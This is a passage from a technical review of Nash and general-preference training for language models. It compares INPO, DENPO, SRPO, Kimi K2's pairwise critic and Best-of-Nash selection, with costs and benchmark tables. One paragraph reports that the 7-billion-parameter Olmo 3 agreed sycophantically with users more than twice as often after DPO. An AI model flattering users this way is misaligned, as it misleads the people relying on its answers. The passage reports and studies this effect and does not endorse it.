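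INPO's 9-point lead over iterative DPO with the BT reward model is too large for this kind of chance to explain. Chance of this kind could explain INPO's 2.6-point lead over SPPO from the Instruct model, and the gains of up to 3 points from replacing a BT model with HRC in the SPPO experiments. ONPO's 4.4-point lead over INPO on Llama is about two standard deviations, and INPO was ahead on Arena-Hard.

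DENPO beats the best INPO setting by 4.6 points (about 7.5 standard errors) with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, by 2.1 points (2.3 standard errors) with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by 4.3 points (2.6 standard errors) on Arena-Hard. With only three runs per method, the last two results are at most suggestive. Choosing the best of four settings after seeing the scores also inflates both methods' results. INPO leads XPO by at least three standard errors on all three measures.

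### A strongest opponent and a fixed one

The Nash guarantee concerns the strongest possible opponent, so scores against a benchmark's fixed opponent are only weak evidence about it. The best INPO model in the 2024 paper beat AlpacaEval's opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, 42.6% of the time after length control. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of at least 50%, because the guarantee applies to the preference source used in training rather than the benchmark's judge, and because an 8-billion-parameter model can't produce every response that GPT-4 Turbo can.

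The duality gap would be a direct test, but computing it requires finding the strongest opponent. Zhou and colleagues calculated it for simulated games with 10 or 100 possible responses, and Wang and colleagues plotted it for Kuhn poker, a simplified card game. Nan and colleagues reported only benchmark scores for the language models trained with DENPO, INPO and XPO.

A tournament between finished models gives a lower bound on a model's duality gap. In Zhou and colleagues' tournament, an EGPO checkpoint beat a mirror-descent checkpoint 57.9% of the time under the training preference model. Ignoring the KL terms, the duality gap is twice the amount by which the strongest possible opponent's win rate exceeds 50%, so the mirror-descent policy's gap is at least 0.158. No other method beat the EGPO checkpoints, so the tournament gives no useful bound for them. An opponent trained specifically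 to beat EGPO would be a much harder test.

When the preferences come from a BT reward model, a strong opponent is easy to build because it only has to find high-scoring responses, which it can sample from the model being tested. Suppose the higher score always wins and there are no ties. If the model writes nine responses, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first eight beats the ninth 8 times out of 9. An opponent that keeps the best of eight samples from the policy would win 89% of the time against any policy whose responses still differ in score. If the BT probabilities decide the winner, the advantage is smaller, but the same test works. With a pairwise preference source, there may be no single best response to find, and researchers would have to train a new opponent against each finished model.

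## What released models use and what the alternatives cost

Developers' choices show whether general-preference methods have spread beyond research experiments, but they are weak evidence about which preference method works best, because habit, available code and cost also influence them. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 on models with public weights describe DPO, BT reward models, pairwise judges and one min-max objective, but none describes training towards a Nash policy. Developers of proprietary models may use other methods.

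### DPO in open pipelines

The Allen Institute for AI trained both its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 model families first with supervised learning on example answers, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

Much of Olmo 3's preference data is labeled by which model wrote each response, without anyone comparing the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this approach, called delta learning, which assumes that the quality gap between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. Further supervised training on answers from Qwen3-32B had made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 worse, but the same answers became useful when paired with much weaker ones. In one Olmo 3 dataset of about 260,000 pairs, 125,000 contain an answer from Qwen3-32B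 and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model's answer is always marked as preferred. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

A single score fits the delta pairs perfectly, because every answer from the larger model can score 1 and every answer from the smaller one 0, so a general preference model could not fit them better. The source of the pairs still affected the result. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and training on the delta pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

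*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows how DPO can fail for reasons unrelated to the BT model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. DPO at first lowered its benchmark accuracy, although the same recipe had not done so in an ordinary model. The developers suspected the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across experts. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with that mechanism on, and for 5% with it off. A researcher who used the first run as a baseline could easily have blamed the DPO loss for the drop in accuracy.

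### Command A's min-max objective

For one stage of training its Command A model, Cohere chose a method that doesn't assume the BT model. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere tried SLiC, IPO, DPO and Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) for instruction following, and that SRPO did best across its evaluation tasks.

SRPO trains two policies. The first answers the prompt with y, and the second is given y and writes a new response, y'. The second is trained to maximise P(y' preferred to y) and the first to minimise it, each with a KL penalty of strength τ. The policies take turns, like the Leader and Follower in Stackelberg training.

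For a fixed y, the second policy faces the usual RLHF problem with P(y' preferred to y) as the reward. The highest value it can reach is

V(y) = τ·log(average of exp(P(y' preferred to y)/τ)), with y' drawn from the second policy's reference policy.

The first policy then faces an RLHF problem of its own, with −V(y) as the reward, so its solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(−V(y)/τ).

V(y) is high when y is easy to improve on. For small τ, V(y) approaches the share of comparisons that y loses to its strongest rival. SRPO's first policy therefore maximises a single score per response, but that score comes from a general preference function and doesn't have to reproduce the pairwise preferences.

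In Xing's three-response example at ε = 0.4, with τ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, this formula gives A 66% of the time, B 31% and C 2%. These are close to the penalised Nash policy's 62%, 31% and 7%, whereas reward training gives B 77% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on how often the dataset compares each pair. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) tested this on a problem with three responses. When the sampling was skewed towards one response, DPO and IPO converged to a different solution, while SRPO's solution hardly changed.

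Cohere's choice is still weak evidence for dropping the BT assumption. The report gives no scores for the four methods, and Cohere describes SRPO as its own invention. The preference pairs came from annotators' ratings of each answer on a scale, so the pairs for any one prompt form a ranking and can't contain a cycle. Cohere also used the SRPO checkpoint only as a starting point. It then trained six supervised expert models, merged them, trained six more with reinforcement learning, merged those, and polished the result.

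Cohere also kept a BT reward model for online preference learning, evaluation and data filtering. It trained the model on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then on about 350,000 better ones. For its most trusted comparisons, it set the target probability to 0.999 instead of 1, which corresponds to a score difference of 6.9 under the BT model instead of an infinite one. This is a simple way to limit the overfitting to unanimous votes that IPO was meant to fix.

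### Pairwise judges as a source of rewards

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses pairwise judgements more directly. For tasks such as creative writing, the model writes several responses and then acts as its own critic, comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the training loss as the average over the K sampled responses of

(r(y) − r̄ − τ·log(π(y)/π_old(y)))²,

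where r(y) is a response's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the K responses, and π_old is the policy that wrote them.

This loss is very close to SPPO's. Suppose r(y) is the response's average win rate against all K responses, counting its comparison with itself as half a win. Then r̄ is 1/2, and dividing the loss by τ² gives (log(π(y)/π_old(y)) − (r(y) − 1/2)/τ)², which is the SPPO loss with η = 1/τ. Kimi K2's training on subjective tasks would then follow a self-play update designed to approach a Nash policy, although the report contains no mention of one.

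Whether it does depends on how the critic's ranking of the responses is converted into r(y), and the report gives no formula for this. If r(y) depends on a response's place in the ranking, three responses that form a cycle would get different rewards, although each beats one of the others and loses to one. Rewards based on win rates would be equal. The critic also changes during training, so the equilibrium would shift even in the self-play version. Kimi K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena in July 2025, but without a comparison run that used a scalar reward model, that placement doesn't show whether pairwise judging helped.

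Nash training differs from other pairwise judging in its choice of opponent. Rewarding wins against a fixed set of answers trains a policy to beat those answers, whereas SPO's self-play rule rewards wins against the policy's own current responses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the self-play rule, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge considers one rubric item at a time, and training adds new items gradually. The newest item gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five items the newest has weight 1/2 and the others 1/8 each. Judging by one criterion at a time should reduce preference cycles within each item, but the weighted total can still contain them.

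Pairwise judgements can also supplement checkable rewards. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses them to assess how software agents behave while solving a task. In preliminary experiments, neither ranking the whole group at once nor grading each attempt against a rubric brought a clear improvement, but the researchers didn't tune either alternative. Rubric grading takes less compute, because the judge evaluates each attempt only once.

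### Tasks with checkable answers

Released models use checkable rewards for much of the training that might otherwise rely on preferences. Kimi K2 uses them for mathematics, science, logic and coding, and keeps its pairwise critic for subjective tasks. It also uses the checkable tasks to keep improving the critic. For code, Command A's reward is the share of unit tests that a response passes, or −1 if the response contains no valid code. Cohere adds preference pairs for style, documentation and formatting, which the tests don't measure.

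None of these pipelines drops preferences completely. *Kimi K3*, a third-party summary of a later Moonshot release, lists supervised training, nine reinforcement-learning experts and distillation from several teachers, but no separate preference stage. The experts may still learn from preference rewards on subjective tasks.

This division of tasks leaves fewer uses for general-preference methods, because a single score is enough when answers are either right or wrong. People are most likely to disagree on the remaining tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended advice.

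### The cost of comparing responses

A pairwise model doesn't have to compare every pair if training uses only the best and worst responses. With eight responses, four first-round comparisons separate winners from losers. Three more among the winners find the best response, and three among the losers find the worst, for a total of ten.

| Responses per prompt | Scalar scores | Tournament for best and worst | Every pair, one order | Every pair, both orders |
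|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 22 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 94 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

The tournament needs few comparisons because it assumes that preferences are mostly transitive. Measuring cycles among the responses requires many more.

Nan and colleagues compared XPO, an online DPO method, with the Nash methods INPO and DENPO, and recorded the resources each method used. Each round used 20,000 prompts and eight H100 GPUs.

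| Method | Responses generated per prompt | Judge evaluations per prompt | Training stages per round | Tokens per round | GPU-hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 16 | 16 | 1 | 100 million | 12.5 |
| INPO | 8 | 20 | 1 | 54 million | 7.2 |
| DENPO | 8 | 16 | 2 | 68 million | 15.9 |

INPO used the most judge evaluations but took the least computing time, 43% less than XPO. It generated half as many responses and took half as many training steps. DENPO took the most computing time because it trains a second model, the explorer, in each round.

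The evaluation counts are also higher than necessary. The judge was a scalar reward model, so each of INPO's ten comparisons meant scoring two responses. Scoring each response once and storing the result would have reduced INPO's count from 20 to 8 and DENPO's from 16 to 6. A real pairwise model can't reuse scores this way. The GPU-hours also don't apply to a large judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Running such a judge could easily take more compute than the rest of the run.

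### The cost of a full run

At these rates, three rounds take about 22 GPU-hours with INPO, 38 with XPO and 48 with DENPO. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports about 40 GPU-hours for one offline preference-training run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 209,000 existing pairs, or 0.7 GPU-seconds per pair. INPO takes 1.3 GPU-seconds per prompt, including sampling and judging. The models and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but compute time alone doesn't rule out Nash training at this scale.

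The DNO re-implementation was considerably more expensive. Tsai and colleagues used four A100 GPUs, and each of the three iterations had three stages:

- Generating five responses per prompt took three to four hours.
- Rating them with GPT-4o took about two hours with parallel requests.
- Training took six to eight hours.

Together, the stages took 33 to 42 hours. The run also made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write the teacher's answers and half to rate responses.

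Real pairwise comparisons would have required many more calls. The six responses to each prompt form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair for all 64,000 prompts would have taken about 960,000 calls, or 1.9 million with both orders. The number of calls may be why a method designed for general preferences ended up with a scalar judge.

Limited software support also makes the alternatives harder to use. Tsai and colleagues found no public implementation of practical DNO and worked from the original paper's description. Practical DNO's update is the DPO loss, so a standard DPO trainer can handle that step, but the developer still has to build the sampling, rating and pair selection. The TRL library has offered Nash-MD-PG, but that version clearly lost to a rewritten Nash-MD in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

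### Finding an equilibrium without training

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and apply the Nash idea when choosing a response. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, propose Best-of-Nash, which samples N responses to a prompt and compares every pair with a pairwise model. A linear program then finds the mixture of these responses with the highest guaranteed win rate against any of them, and the user gets a response drawn at random from that mixture. If one response beats all the others, the program always picks it. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the same mixture with repeated self-play updates and takes much less time than the linear program once the comparisons are done.

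Both methods come with bounds on the duality gap. For Best-of-Nash, given enough samples, the gap is at most 3·ε·C, where ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs from the base model and C is one divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response. The bound depends on C because the typical error can be small even when the error on one rare pair is large. With 100 equally likely responses, a typical error of one percentage point could mean that a single pair is wrong by 71 points. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case. The bound is useless for language models because, with a typical error of 10 points, it exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, whenever any response has a probability below 30%.

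In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the chosen response with a reference answer. Draws count as half a win in the table. "Best average" means choosing the response with the highest average win rate against the other 63.

| Dataset | One random response | Best average | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
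| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Nearly all the gain comes from choosing among 64 responses. Choosing by the equilibrium instead of the best average adds one to three points, which could easily be chance with only 100 prompts per dataset. In 73.8% of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, the response with the best average also beat every other response head to head, so Best-of-Nash made the same choice. They argue that this agreement is a property of the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant. That is a fair point about guarantees, but the agreement still limits how much a user could gain from computing the equilibrium.

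Another of their experiments tests the BT assumption almost directly. They trained a BT reward model and a pairwise model from the same 4-billion-parameter base on the same HelpSteer2 data, then used each to choose among 128 responses. The BT model's choices won 64.0% of comparisons, and the pairwise model's choices, made with Best-of-Nash, won 68.0%. A random response won 47.0%. With only 100 prompts, the four-point lead could be due to chance. The pairwise model needed 8,128 comparisons per prompt, while the BT model needed 128 scores.

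Selection also beat Nash training in one test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning with Nash-MD-PG scored 41.5%, compared with 50.5% for Best-of-Nash and 52.0% for Nash Mirror Descent. But the fine-tuned model generated only one response, while the other two methods selected from 64. Hosseini and colleagues describe only one fine-tuning setting, and Nash-MD-PG had already performed poorly elsewhere. Applying the same selection to the fine-tuned model would have shown whether the gains from training and selection add up.

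Selection is most attractive when a developer can't change the weights, as with models available only through an API. But it needs new samples and comparisons for every question. A full INPO run in Nan and colleagues' experiment used 600,000 comparisons, and Best-of-Nash with 64 responses per question uses that many after about 300 questions. Selection also can't produce a good answer that the base model never samples.
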